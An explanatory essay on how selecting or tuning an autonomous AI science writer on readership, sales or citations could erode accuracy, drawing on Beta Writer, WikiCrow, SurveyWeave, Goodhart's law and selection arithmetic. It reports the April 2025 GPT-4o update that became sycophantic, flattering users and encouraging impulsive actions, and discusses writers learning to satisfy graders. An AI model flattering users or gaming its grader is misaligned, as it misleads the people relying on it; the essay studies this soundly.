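# How readership and citation metrics can turn an autonomous AI writer into an optimiser

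## An AI that writes without supervision and without a goal

An autonomous AI writer is a system that finds scientific papers, reads them and turns them into articles or books without a person directing each step. The academic publisher Springer Nature released a book by an early system of this kind in 2019, and research groups have built far more capable ones since. The newer systems run on large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to continue a passage one word or part of a word at a time.

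The people who build these writers want, above all, text that reports the papers accurately. But publishing a book also produces numbers that have little to do with accuracy, such as downloads, sales and citations in later work. These are outcome metrics, meaning numbers that arrive after publication and depend on what readers do. An owner who has them will be tempted to use them, perhaps by keeping the instructions that produced the popular books or by retraining the model. AI researchers call a system an optimiser if it steers towards a target and keeps doing so when conditions change. Can a writer that started with no aim beyond accuracy become one?

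The running example is an imaginary AI system that each month gathers the new papers in a field, such as battery chemistry, sorts them into chapters and writes a book about them. Nobody assigns the chapters or approves the drafts. Its builders designed it to write text that matches the papers, and they judge it only on that. It is an accuracy-only writer, so the number of copies a book sells has no effect on what it does next.

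### Working alone and wanting something

A system is autonomous if it works without human direction at each step. It is goal-directed if it chooses actions because of the effects it expects them to have on the world. Software can have either property without the other, although the two tend to occur together in people, since someone who works unsupervised for months usually wants something out of it.

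| | Not goal-directed | Goal-directed |
|---|---|---|
| **A person directs each step** | A translation program that renders whatever sentence the user types in | A headline adviser that proposes the wording it predicts will draw the most clicks, while an editor approves each one |
| **Autonomous** | The accuracy-only writer | A trading program that buys and sells on its own because it predicts a profit |

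The accuracy-only writer does have a task, and its steps serve that task. If a first search finds too little, for example, it searches again. Someone could fairly call this a goal, but the task is only to make the text agree with a set of papers. The writer makes no choice in order to affect what a reader will think, buy or cite. "Goal-directed" here always refers to outcomes outside the text.

### Beta Writer

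The cover of the 2019 book *Lithium-Ion Batteries* credits it to Beta Writer, a program from Christian Chiarcos's computational linguistics group at Goethe University Frankfurt. Schwenkenbecher (2020) describes the four steps in *Die Schreib-Maschine*, as Chiarcos explained them.

First the team filtered possible sources using keywords from subject experts, which left 1,086 English-language publications, all from Springer Nature's library. The program then repeatedly grouped the most similar texts to form a tree, which became the chapters and sections. It dropped papers that resembled no others, and the operator could set the number of chapters and the length of each summary. Next, the program selected each paper's most important sentences, using an older graph-based method alongside a newer neural network, and reworded them by cutting, substituting and reordering parts. Every reworded sentence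 kept a reference to its source. The bibliography was added last, along with the chemical formulas, which the team had replaced with placeholders at the start. The finished book summarises a little over 150 articles.

Chiarcos told The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Robots Are Writing* (2019) that it was "completely unclear how to evaluate a machine-generated book". Developers normally test a system against examples that people have made by hand, but nobody was going to write ten 250-page overviews of battery research for a test. Instead, chemistry and battery experts at Springer Nature compared interim versions, and the team adjusted the balance between its methods based on which ones they preferred. Schwenkenbecher notes that the experts valued technical accuracy much more than graceful prose.

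There was no standard against which to compute an error rate, so the evidence about mistakes comes from reviewers. The publisher deliberately left the text unedited to show the state of the technology. Chemistry World found that large passages read well, but that a sentence on page 166 included the words "makes attempting to investigation the properties of polymer electrolytes correctly". Physics Today's *Here come the robot authors* (2019) judged the writing dull but mostly successful at organising the material, under chapter titles such as "Models, SOC, Maximum, Time, Cell, Data, Parameters". Axios' *An AI-written science book* observed that many sections consisted of a single paragraph about a single paper.

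The book was free and, by Schwenkenbecher's count, had 357,000 downloads and 14 citations after about a year. None of the four steps uses these numbers. But Springer Nature's Henning Schoenenberger told The Scholarly Kitchen that the publisher meant to refine settings like page count and summary length through user research. Readers would then influence the text, even without machine learning.

### WikiCrow and PaperQA

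FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, came closer to a writer that runs by itself. *WikiCrow* (Rodriques, 2023) reports that 15,616 human genes had either no Wikipedia article or only a stub. The group's system drafted an article for each in a few days, with fifty copies running in parallel and each copy taking about eight minutes per article.

WikiCrow gets its material from PaperQA, a program that uses the scientific literature to answer questions. In PaperQA2, the 2024 version, a language model turns the question into a keyword search. The software splits the papers it finds into chunks and ranks them by similarity to the question. A language model then summarises what each top chunk says about the question and scores its relevance, and a model writes a cited answer from a prompt containing the best summaries. The program can vary the order of these steps, for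 example by searching again with other words if the first search finds too little, or by following the citations to and from a useful paper. For a gene article, WikiCrow sends PaperQA several questions about the gene's structure, function, interactions and clinical significance, and a short script joins the answers.

FutureHouse judged WikiCrow by whether its statements agreed with their sources. For the first version, it drew 100 statements at random and checked whether each had a relevant citation and whether the cited literature contained the information. About 9% of the statements were incorrect. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter comparison on 240 genes that already had full Wikipedia articles. Experts graded 375 statements without knowing which came from WikiCrow. They found that 13.5% of WikiCrow's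 statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Another 3.5% of WikiCrow's statements had no citation, compared with 13.6% of Wikipedia's. A WikiCrow article cost $4.48 on average.

The 13.5% figure overstates how often WikiCrow got the science wrong. FutureHouse reviewed the 23 failures itself and classed 12 as faults of reasoning, such as a claim that went further than its source, 10 as probably true statements with the wrong reference attached, and one as trivial. That puts the rate of real misreadings near 7%. Even if this classification is wrong, a writer that aims only at accuracy still makes errors at a rate well above zero. Evidence that chasing readers damages accuracy would have to show a change from that baseline.

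FutureHouse said that it also optimised PaperQA2. The team wrote 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers are deep inside particular papers, and used the scores to guide the design. As a precaution, it wrote 101 of them only after most of the engineering was done, and accuracy on those was about the same. This is selection, which means keeping some designs, prompts or drafts and dropping others, without changing any model. The team selected for accuracy, but the method would work just as well with another metric.

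### The nearest systems in 2026

*SurveyWeave* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the system most similar to the running example. Three agents (language models that act through software tools) divide the work of writing a long scientific survey. One handles the papers, one the outline and one the text. They collect and filter papers, compare several possible outlines, assign papers to sections and write a short trial draft to find overlaps before writing the full one. Each agent reviews the others' work, and if a problem turns up during writing, they can go back and repair the outline or the paper collection. A survey takes about 113 minutes and costs $27.8.

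SurveyWeave scored about 98 out of 100 for evidence reliability across 36 topics. This score is not comparable with WikiCrow's, because the judges were the same language models that SurveyWeave runs on. They also scored coverage, synthesis, new insight and presentation, so SurveyWeave's builders wanted more than accuracy, but all these criteria are features of the text. A person still has to choose the topic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could search the whole literature for areas where a survey would be worthwhile, and a publisher would probably define "worthwhile" by citations or readership.

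Reliability remains the weak point of these systems. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a review of the field, counts literature and writing agents among the most mature products in automated research, but finds no widely adopted survey generator that certifies its references are free of fabrication and misattribution. Its main concern is confident synthesis that merges several papers into a claim none of them makes. Overgeneralisation, a related fault, accounted for 51% of the citation errors in AutoSurvey, a 2024 system, according to a summary reproduced in *DeepSurvey* (2026).

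These writers already handle citation counts. PaperQA2 attaches a source paper's count to the summaries it works from, and SurveyWeave uses counts to rank the older papers it might include in a section. Popularity therefore has some influence on what the machines write about. But the counts are for other people's papers and don't show how the machines' own articles fared.

Other systems do their own research instead of relying on existing papers. The AI Scientist, described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), comes up with research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the manuscript. One of its papers passed the first round of peer review at a machine learning workshop. Checking such a paper against its sources would do little to show whether its findings are correct, because the system produced the main evidence itself.

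### Tools and services

The idea that a very capable machine need not pursue a goal predates all of these systems. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed that an AI built as an agent would be dangerous but thought developers had no need to build one. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver, who then drives. In a passage reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he adds that one could fit a utility function, a formula that ranks outcomes by desirability, to what Google Maps does, but this would not mean the program is trying to maximise one.

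Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied that a tool AI would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent, and others have argued that commercial pressure turns tools into agents. A more immediate problem for the accuracy-only writer is that it lacks one of Google Maps' two safeguards. Google Maps has no goal, and a person decides whether to take its advice. A system that publishes its own books has no such person, so its safety depends entirely on its having no goal.

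In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) extended the idea to advanced AI as a whole, which he proposed treating as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task, with agents as only one kind of product among many. His example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe was translation. A translator can use broad knowledge of the world without planning to change it, and much the same is true of a program that summarises chemistry.

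Drexler also discussed a harder case, an AI adviser whose developers score it on results. If the score measures how well things turn out for the client, the adviser can raise it by getting the client to follow its advice, which gives it a reason to manipulate. If the score measures how well things would turn out supposing the client followed the plan, persuading the client doesn't raise it. A book can likewise be scored on whether it is right, supposing somebody reads it, or on whether it gets somebody to read it. Drexler warned that competition may still favour systems with "perversely appealing messages".

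### What goes into the score

A language model consists largely of weights, often many billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each next word. Training changes these weights. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a text, some procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring texts more likely. From here on, "tuning" means any change to the weights that makes higher-scoring outputs more likely.

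Real scores can be slow or expensive to get. Expert checks take days, and citations take years. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score, and use its predictions during tuning. Each prediction is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality people want.

Suppose a developer tunes the accuracy-only writer. Let *t* be the text and *s* the papers it reports on, so the accuracy score is a function *A*(*t*, *s*). Tuning raises the average of *A* over the texts the model produces. Readership is a different function, *M*(*t*, *w*), where *w* is the state of the world after publication, such as who came across the book, what else was on sale and what people cared about that month. Nothing from *w* enters *A*, so although accurate books may turn out to be popular, their popularity doesn't affect the weights. The developer could compute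 the score, update the weights and delete the book unread, and the resulting writer would be the same as if the book had been published.

*A* is itself a proxy. If a person or another model does the grading, a sentence that merely appears well supported can earn the same score as one that is, so an accuracy-only writer might learn to satisfy its grader. "Accuracy" here also means only fidelity to the sources, which does not guarantee truth. On an LSE blog, the sociologist Harry Collins recalled a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joseph Weber claimed new support for his early detections of gravitational waves. Collins asked around among specialists and could not find one who had read it, because Weber's credibility had sunk so low. A program reading the journal would have no way of knowing this.

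The systems described above are simpler than this in one respect. Zhang and colleagues trained no language model, and PaperQA2 calls general-purpose models from commercial developers. The prompts, checks and choice of design impose the demand for accuracy, while the underlying models still have the habits their developers trained into them, including habits that people rated highly.

### The question

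Suppose the owner of an accuracy-only writer starts choosing among its drafts, prompts or model versions, or tuning its weights, using an outcome metric such as readership or citations. What happens to the accuracy of the books, and what, if anything, has become an optimiser?

The mildest answer is that the text is optimised, meaning that it has some of its features because earlier texts with those features scored well. Apples have no goals, but they are sweet because generations of growers kept the sweeter trees. A catchy chapter title can come about in the same way.

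A stronger claim is that the writer, the published books, the metric and the owner's rule for what to keep together form an optimising loop that steers the writing. If readers' tastes change, the figures change, the owner keeps different versions, and the books change to match. This can happen even if the model in the loop has no representation of a reader.

The strongest claim is that the writer itself has become an optimiser, meaning that it now chooses words and topics for the effect it expects them to have on readers. Rising sales cannot establish this claim about what happens inside the model, because the optimising loop alone would also raise sales.

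## How readership and sales figures reach the text

A writer that aims only for accuracy ignores its sales figures, so they can affect its books only if somebody acts on them or builds software that does. Both take effort, so the owner needs a reason to do either.

### The economic argument

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern compares tools such as Google Maps with agent AIs, which act by themselves and learn from the results through reinforcement learning. Gwern expects agents to displace tools because they are worth more money and end up more capable.

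The argument about money starts with the incentive to remove the people who check a tool's work. SurveyWeave writes a survey in about two hours. If an editor then spent sixteen hours checking it, the total would be eighteen hours. Software that wrote instantly would cut that only to sixteen, whereas dropping the editor would cut it to two. The faster the software gets, the more a competitor gains by dropping the editor. Gwern adds that people want a tool's output only as a means to something else, as drivers want directions in order to arrive. A commercial publisher likewise wants paying readers, and values fidelity to the sources at least partly as a way of getting them.

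The argument about capability is that a system learns more if it can try things and see what happens. Software that learns from its users whether a result was useful should deliver more relevant results. Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to act like a tool and only give its answer. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

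But "good" here means good at earning the reward. If the reward is sales, the proof implies that an agent could sell at least as many books as the accuracy-only writer, but it implies nothing about how many errors its books would contain. The running example also has no editor left to remove, so only the part of the argument about learning from results applies to it.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, estimates the economic advantage of agents by modelling one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which it can replace them. The second grew 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average. Sytsma calls this unsurprising, because the model ties growth in the first economy to the human population and removes that limit in the second. He presents the two economies as extreme cases and assumes that the agents are safe. The result suggests that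 governments and investors could have a large incentive to favour agents, but it doesn't show whether a publisher should look at its sales figures. Gwern's reading list includes Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* as the opposing view, that narrow tools still outcompete agents in the market.

For a publisher, the argument comes down to four premises:

1. The owner sees the outcomes.
2. Outcomes differ between versions of the text.
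3. The owner keeps the versions that do better.
4. Rivals do the same, so an owner who abstains loses readers to them.

Some buyers do pay for accuracy. A library, a reference publisher or an engineer who needs the right voltage has little use for a gripping but inaccurate book.

An owner who sells to such buyers can still see outcomes. Online shops count sales automatically, while FutureHouse needed experts to grade WikiCrow's statements one by one, so outcome figures will usually be easier to collect than accuracy figures. A publisher that sells to professionals would also see outcomes such as renewals, complaints and requests for corrections. These are probably better guides to accuracy than downloads are, but they still depend on what readers do.

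Whether outcomes differ between versions depends on what readers can notice. Anyone who opened *Lithium-Ion Batteries* at page 166 could see the broken sentence, but a reader would have to look up the cited paper to discover a misreported measurement. A different title may therefore change sales within a week, while a different error rate could leave them unchanged for years. A library can ask a specialist to inspect a book before buying it, but the specialist will still check only a sample of its claims. Buyers who want accuracy therefore often have to pay for a book with a reputation for it.

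### What publishers do now

Makers of AI podcasts have been unusually open about how they work. In 2025, Inception Point AI, a start-up with eight employees, released about 3,000 episodes a week. According to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* (2025), AI models scanned the internet and gave the staff lists of possible subjects. Once the staff had picked a subject and matched it with an artificial host, the software took about an hour to make the episode. Each episode cost about a dollar and needed only 20 listeners to make a profit, so the company could afford to try almost anything and see what attracted listeners.

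The network already had a biography series about the American conservative activist Charlie Kirk when he was killed, and its software produced an episode on his death. When demand for that episode rose, the team made several more about the killing and its aftermath.

Staff listened to the Kirk episodes before release, as they did with other hard news. But the chief executive, Jeanine Wright, told Podcast Business Journal that there was "no way" staff could listen to most of what the company published. The company had several language models check for invented claims instead. It could count the audience for every episode, including the many that no person had checked.

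Pocket FM, an Indian company that sells serialised audio fiction, tests stories more systematically. According to Mint's *Pocket FM's microtransactions, AI use in content creation are driving growth*, it first used trailers of 30 to 40 seconds, and later cuts of 10 to 15 minutes, to find out which stories to expand. A 200-hour series used to take up to two years to launch and assess, and the company says it can now produce one in about a month. Its early AI output drew a backlash from users, but its chief operating officer says the quality is now high enough to guide decisions about what to commission. Accuracy hardly matters in fiction, but cheaper drafts would also mean more candidates to choose from in science books.

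Established publishers appear more cautious. Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc* (2026) found that they often use AI internally to speed up repetitive work such as data analysis, and externally for chatbots and search. Business Insider, however, announced a month-long trial of AI-written news stories. Search Engine Roundtable's *Business Insider To Use AI To Publish Quick News Stories* lists questions Business Insider planned to ask afterwards, including how to improve the tool and whether it freed staff for more distinctive journalism. The list doesn't mention audience figures, but it doesn't rule out their use. Springer Nature, which intended to adjust Beta Writer's settings through user research, is still the closest case to the running example.

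How a publisher earns its money probably matters a good deal. The Reuters Institute's *Journalism, media, and technology trends and predictions 2026* (2026) reports that upmarket subscription publishers with strong direct traffic can see a path to long-term profit, while those that depend on advertising and print fear sharp falls in revenue. A publisher with loyal subscribers can ignore a bad week of clicks but not cancellations, and people renew out of habit or pleasure as well as trust. So even granting the reply about accuracy, the owner still watches figures, though different ones and over a longer period.

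Demand for facts also exists outside the professional market. Infobae's *Crecen los pódcast automáticos* (2026) describes a twice-daily, AI-made podcast about the Epstein files that had some success in the charts. Its creator, Adam Levy, thought people wanted the information without emotion or lies. The podcast's success is evidence that a factual style can attract an audience, but it does not show that the audience rewards correct facts.

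Many rivals adopted the same cheap methods. The directory Podcast Index recorded 10,871 new podcast feeds over nine days, and Realtid's *AI-poddar tar över* reports that 4,243 of them, or 39%, showed signs of being AI-generated. Infobae reports that Inception Point alone produced 23.6% of the new podcasts in the directory. Some of the money also depends directly on having an audience. The hosting service RSS.com admits a new show to its advertising programme only if the show has had at least ten listeners in the past month.

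But an owner who abstains loses out only if the rivals' method works, and the evidence that it does is poor. Infobae noted that the volume of AI podcasts did not clearly match any mass demand, and that some observers thought the companies were aiming at investors more than listeners. In September 2026, Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* reported that Inception Point's network had shrunk from 10,000 active shows that spring to 300, and that the company was no longer trying to make money from them. Wright conceded that some of the publicity had been "a PR strategy to get attention", but denied that the catalogue was a stunt.

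Competition can also push publishers toward quality. The journalist Jason Koebler, in *The Media's Pivot to AI Is Not Real*, argues that a news publisher can't outproduce people who put out thousands of articles a day without caring about facts and still do well in search results. He advises publishers to compete on quality and find a human audience directly. The economic argument is therefore fairly strong for an owner who relies on advertising and has cheap drafts to compare. It is much weaker for one whose customers would notice a serious error and leave over it.

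### Seven routes into the writing

An owner can let readership and sales figures influence the text by several routes, some of which convey far more about readers than others. This information can be roughly measured in bits, where one bit is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. A choice between *n* versions can carry at most log₂ *n* bits about what readers preferred, so choosing between two drafts carries at most one bit and choosing between five carries at most about 2.3.

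The table runs from the least direct route to the most direct. The times are rough estimates for a writer like the running example.

| Route | What changes | What comes back about readers | Time per round | Does anyone intend to optimise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report nobody acts on | Nothing | Nothing reaches the writer | None | No |
| An editor rewrites the prompt after a weak month | The instructions | One total, plus the editor's guess at the reason | A month or so | Often not; the editor is fixing a problem |
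| An A/B test between drafts | Which draft stays on sale | Up to log₂ *n* bits for *n* drafts | Hours to weeks | Yes, for that text |
| Choosing which model version to keep | The model behind all later books | One bit, if the choice is to keep or replace | Weeks to months | Perhaps only to get a better model |
| A sales dashboard in the writer's context | What the model reads before it writes | Every figure on display | The next draft | Not necessarily; the owner may see it as background |
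| Tuning on a reward model | The weights | Patterns across many past texts and their figures | Days to weeks, once the data exist | Yes, perhaps alongside other aims |
| Tuning on live feedback | The weights, again and again | Responses to the system's own texts | Minutes for clicks, years for citations | Yes |

A sales report cannot harm the text unless someone acts on it. Even cancelling a series because of poor sales counts as acting on it, since that decision determines which books exist.

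An editor who sees a weak month might tell the writer to open every chapter with a surprising result. The monthly total can't show what put readers off, so this instruction comes mostly from the editor's assumptions about readers. A holiday may even have caused the fall. Still, an editor who revises the prompt every month and keeps whichever version preceded a good month is running a slow, noisy experiment, even if unintentionally.

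An A/B test is a more careful experiment, in which the owner shows different versions to randomly chosen groups of readers and compares the results. The random choice makes it unlikely that the groups differed to begin with. Inception Point used a looser method, sometimes launching five versions of a show under different titles to see which did best, according to India Weekly. The winning title affects only that show, and the model writes the next script as before unless somebody turns the result into an instruction.

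Choosing a model version has a much wider effect. Suppose the owner tries a new language model for a month, sees sales rise and keeps it. That choice conveys only one bit of information about readers, and no one has trained the model on sales. Yet every later book will have all of that model's habits, including ones nobody compared, such as a tendency to leave out caveats.

A dashboard influences the model through its context, the text it reads when it writes, such as its instructions and the papers. If the context also includes the sales of all previous books, the model might notice that titles with questions in them sold well and write another one. The model, rather than the editor, is then guessing what readers want. Whether it uses the figures this way depends on its instructions and earlier training. The dashboard doesn't change the model's weights, so removing it removes its influence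 on the next draft, except for anything the model has saved in its notes.

A developer can train a reward model to predict readership from past texts and their figures, then tune the writer on its predictions without showing any drafts to readers. Records of other people's books are enough to begin with, so an owner could do this before selling any copies. But the predictions are least reliable for kinds of writing missing from the records.

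Live feedback can overcome that weakness. The system publishes a text, the developer updates the weights according to the response, and the changed model writes the next text. Gwern illustrates the difference with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved by playing against itself, which led it to positions that never occurred in those games. A writer with live feedback could similarly discover a style that no human author has tried and learn from real readers that it works.

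### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI used two of these kinds of feedback together on GPT-4o, a language model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the resulting version within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. GPT-4o was replying to users in conversation, so the figures measured approval of its answers, not sales. OpenAI published an account on 29 April and a more detailed one on 2 May.

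The later account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates its models. OpenAI fine-tunes a base model on good responses written by people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The relative weight of the signals affects how the model behaves.

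For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that it had tested separately, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's replies. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user too much. OpenAI thinks the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

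OpenAI's checks before release then failed to stop the problem. The model did well on the company's standard tests, none of which tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

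OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, among other figures, so user approval influenced the model twice, first through the reward and then through the decision to release it. This made the test a poor way to catch the fault, because a model that had learned to win approval would do well on a measure of approval. A publisher would have the same problem if it tuned an AI writer on predicted sales and then tested it on actual sales.

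The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Besides flattering people, it was validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

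How much of this was due to the thumbs data is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account describes a test that removed only that signal. OpenAI also found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The company was investigating its own mistake, which is a reason for caution, but it did make the unflattering admission that it had overruled its testers.

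The episode also does not show that GPT-4o had a goal of its own. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a definition of sycophancy in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval, but training on approval and then selecting for it could produce agreeable answers even if nothing in the model represents approval as an aim.

The two accounts also propose different remedies. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback and will give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would replace a fast outcome metric with a slower one. The later account promises tests for sycophancy and says that faults in behaviour can block a release even when the A/B results are good. OpenAI does not propose to stop training on user feedback in either account.

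## What selection on readership or citations does to accuracy

An owner who chooses between drafts by their sales may end up with more or less accurate books, depending on whether accurate drafts tend to sell better. A short formula gives the size of the effect.

### The arithmetic of choosing a draft

Suppose the writer produces ten drafts from the same papers, and the owner keeps the one with the highest value of some outcome metric *M*. Each draft also has an accuracy *A*, which the owner never looks at. On average, the accuracy of the kept draft will differ from that of a typical draft by

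Cov(*A*, *M*) / SD(*M*) × *i*

SD(*M*) is the standard deviation of the metric, or how widely the drafts differ on it. Cov(*A*, *M*) is the covariance, which is positive if drafts with a high *M* tend to be more accurate and negative if they tend to be less accurate. The selection strength, *i*, is how many standard deviations the kept draft scores above the average draft on *M*.

The kept draft's value of *M* exceeds the average by *i* × SD(*M*). If accuracy changes linearly with the metric, *A* changes by Cov(*A*, *M*) / SD(*M*)² for each extra unit of *M*. Multiplying the two gives the formula, *i* × Cov(*A*, *M*) / SD(*M*). Animal breeders use the same calculation to predict how choosing the heaviest animals will change another trait, such as fertility.

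When the metric follows a bell curve, *i* depends only on the number of drafts, and for ten drafts it is about 1.54. Suppose the metric and accuracy are both standardised to have a standard deviation of 1. If their covariance is +0.6, choosing the draft with the highest metric out of ten raises accuracy by 0.6 × 1.54, or 0.92 standard deviations, whereas a covariance of −0.2 lowers it by 0.31.

| Drafts to choose from | Selection strength | Change in accuracy, covariance +0.6 | Change in accuracy, covariance −0.2 |
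|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | +0.34 | −0.11 |
| 5 | 1.16 | +0.70 | −0.23 |
| 10 | 1.54 | +0.92 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | +1.50 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | +1.94 | −0.65 |

A loss of 0.31 standard deviations is small. If each of 100 statements in a draft independently had a 13.5% chance of a fault, which was WikiCrow's rate of unsupported citations, the standard deviation between drafts would be about 3.4 faults, so the loss would be roughly one more fault per draft. But the damage can build up if the owner keeps the winning prompt, writes the next drafts from variants of it and chooses again, because any part of the difference that came from the prompt rather than luck carries over to the next round.

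The effect of selection on accuracy depends on how accuracy covaries with readership or citations among the drafts the owner chooses from. Ten drafts by one competent writer could differ mainly in how exciting they sound, even though careful books may well outsell careless ones across a whole bookshop. The owner's choice would then have little to do with care.

### Why the sign can change

The covariance can also change as selection goes on. Suppose that drafts differ in two ways. Some explain the papers more clearly and correctly than others, which improves both accuracy and readership. Some also exaggerate more, perhaps by leaving out caveats, which attracts readers but costs accuracy. Call the first quality *h*, for honest, and the second *e*, and let

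*A* = *h* − ½*e*
*M* = *h* + *e*

If *h* and *e* vary independently, the covariance of accuracy and readership is Var(*h*) − ½Var(*e*), where Var is the variance. At the start, the drafts might vary widely in both *h* and *e*, with each variance equal to 1. The covariance is then +0.5, and keeping the most-read of ten drafts raises accuracy by 0.54 on average.

After many rounds, every draft is well ordered and clearly written, so there is little honest improvement left to choose. Suppose Var(*h*) has fallen to 0.1 while the drafts still vary as much as before in how far they exaggerate. The covariance is now −0.4, and the same procedure lowers accuracy by 0.59. Expected readership still rises, by 1.61 compared with 2.18 in the first case, so an owner who looks only at readership would see steady progress.

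Repairing the garbled sentence on page 166 of Beta Writer's book would have been an early improvement that pleased readers and made the meaning clearer, but it could be made only once. Fidelity to the sources also has a limit, since a text can at most agree with its papers completely, whereas a writer can always make a claim a little bolder.

It is much less certain how soon the sign changes, if it does. New papers give the writer new things to explain every month, so it may never run out of honest improvements. Wild exaggeration can also put readers off. An owner who discards inaccurate drafts before looking at sales would also reduce the variation in *e*.

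Very high scores pose a different problem. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a metric equal to the real goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a higher score still indicates more of the real goal, though less than the score suggests. If huge errors are common enough compared with huge values of the goal, the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. A few titles get far more sales and citations than the rest, so an owner who copies only those titles might be copying the errors.

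### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separated four mechanisms that people had been calling by this name: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

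In the regressional form, the metric mixes quality with luck. A book's sales reflect its quality plus accidents, such as a kind review or a slow month for rival titles. Picking the best seller therefore selects for luck as well as quality, and the next book in the same style will probably sell less well. If luck and quality contribute equally to the variance, only half of the best seller's lead is due to quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and calls the regressional form the easiest to handle because the chooser can discount the score in advance. Luck by itself makes the improvement smaller than expected but cannot turn it into a loss.

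In the extremal form, pursuing a high score leads outside the range where the metric was a good guide. Suppose that past books had chapters of 20 to 40 pages, and that the shorter ones sold better and contained fewer errors. The owner concludes that shorter is better and keeps selecting until chapters are three pages long, with no room to state the conditions under which each result holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions of this: the owner may have assumed a linear relationship where the real one curves, or a different process may take over at the extreme. Their example of the second is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind is stronger than it can withstand.

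The causal form arises when an owner acts on something that accompanies accuracy but doesn't cause it. Careful authors tend to check their sources and write detailed indexes, and libraries like to buy books with an index. An owner who picks existing books with good indexes will therefore tend to pick careful authors, but instructing the AI writer to add an index gets the library sales without any more checking. In the crudest case, the owner changes the metric directly, for example by counting free copies as sales.

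The adversarial form needs a second party with its own aims. SurveyWeave uses citation counts to help rank the older papers it might include, so researchers who knew this could cite one another to get into its surveys. A reward can also lead people to game a measure. In a story that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as doubtful history, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras for the money. A marketing team with a bonus for downloads might split one book into twelve files to raise the count.

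The AI writer could be the second party in the adversarial form, but only if it had aims beyond the text. The other three forms can affect a writer with no goal at all, so the adversarial form fits awkwardly with them. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use. It also argues that the regressional form stretches the law beyond what Goodhart seems to have meant. That complaint is fair, because a metric can overstate the quality of the top scorer without its relationship to quality having collapsed.

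### How far selection moves the writer

Keeping the best of *n* drafts changes what gets published without changing the model. Researchers measure the size of this change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance. For each published text, they ask how many times more likely the selection made it, take the logarithm, and average over the texts. With no selection the distance is zero. For the best of *n* drafts the usual formula is

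KL distance = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ten drafts give 1.40 and a thousand give 5.91. In bits, the distance for ten drafts is about 2.0, which is within the ceiling of 3.3 bits on what one choice among ten can carry.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is only an upper limit. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with the number of samples. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same text twice, which will be true of whole books but perhaps not of titles drawn from a short list.

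The formula includes neither accuracy nor sales, so choosing among ten drafts for accuracy moves the published text as far from the original writer as choosing among ten for sales. The distance therefore doesn't show whether the text moved toward accuracy or toward sales.

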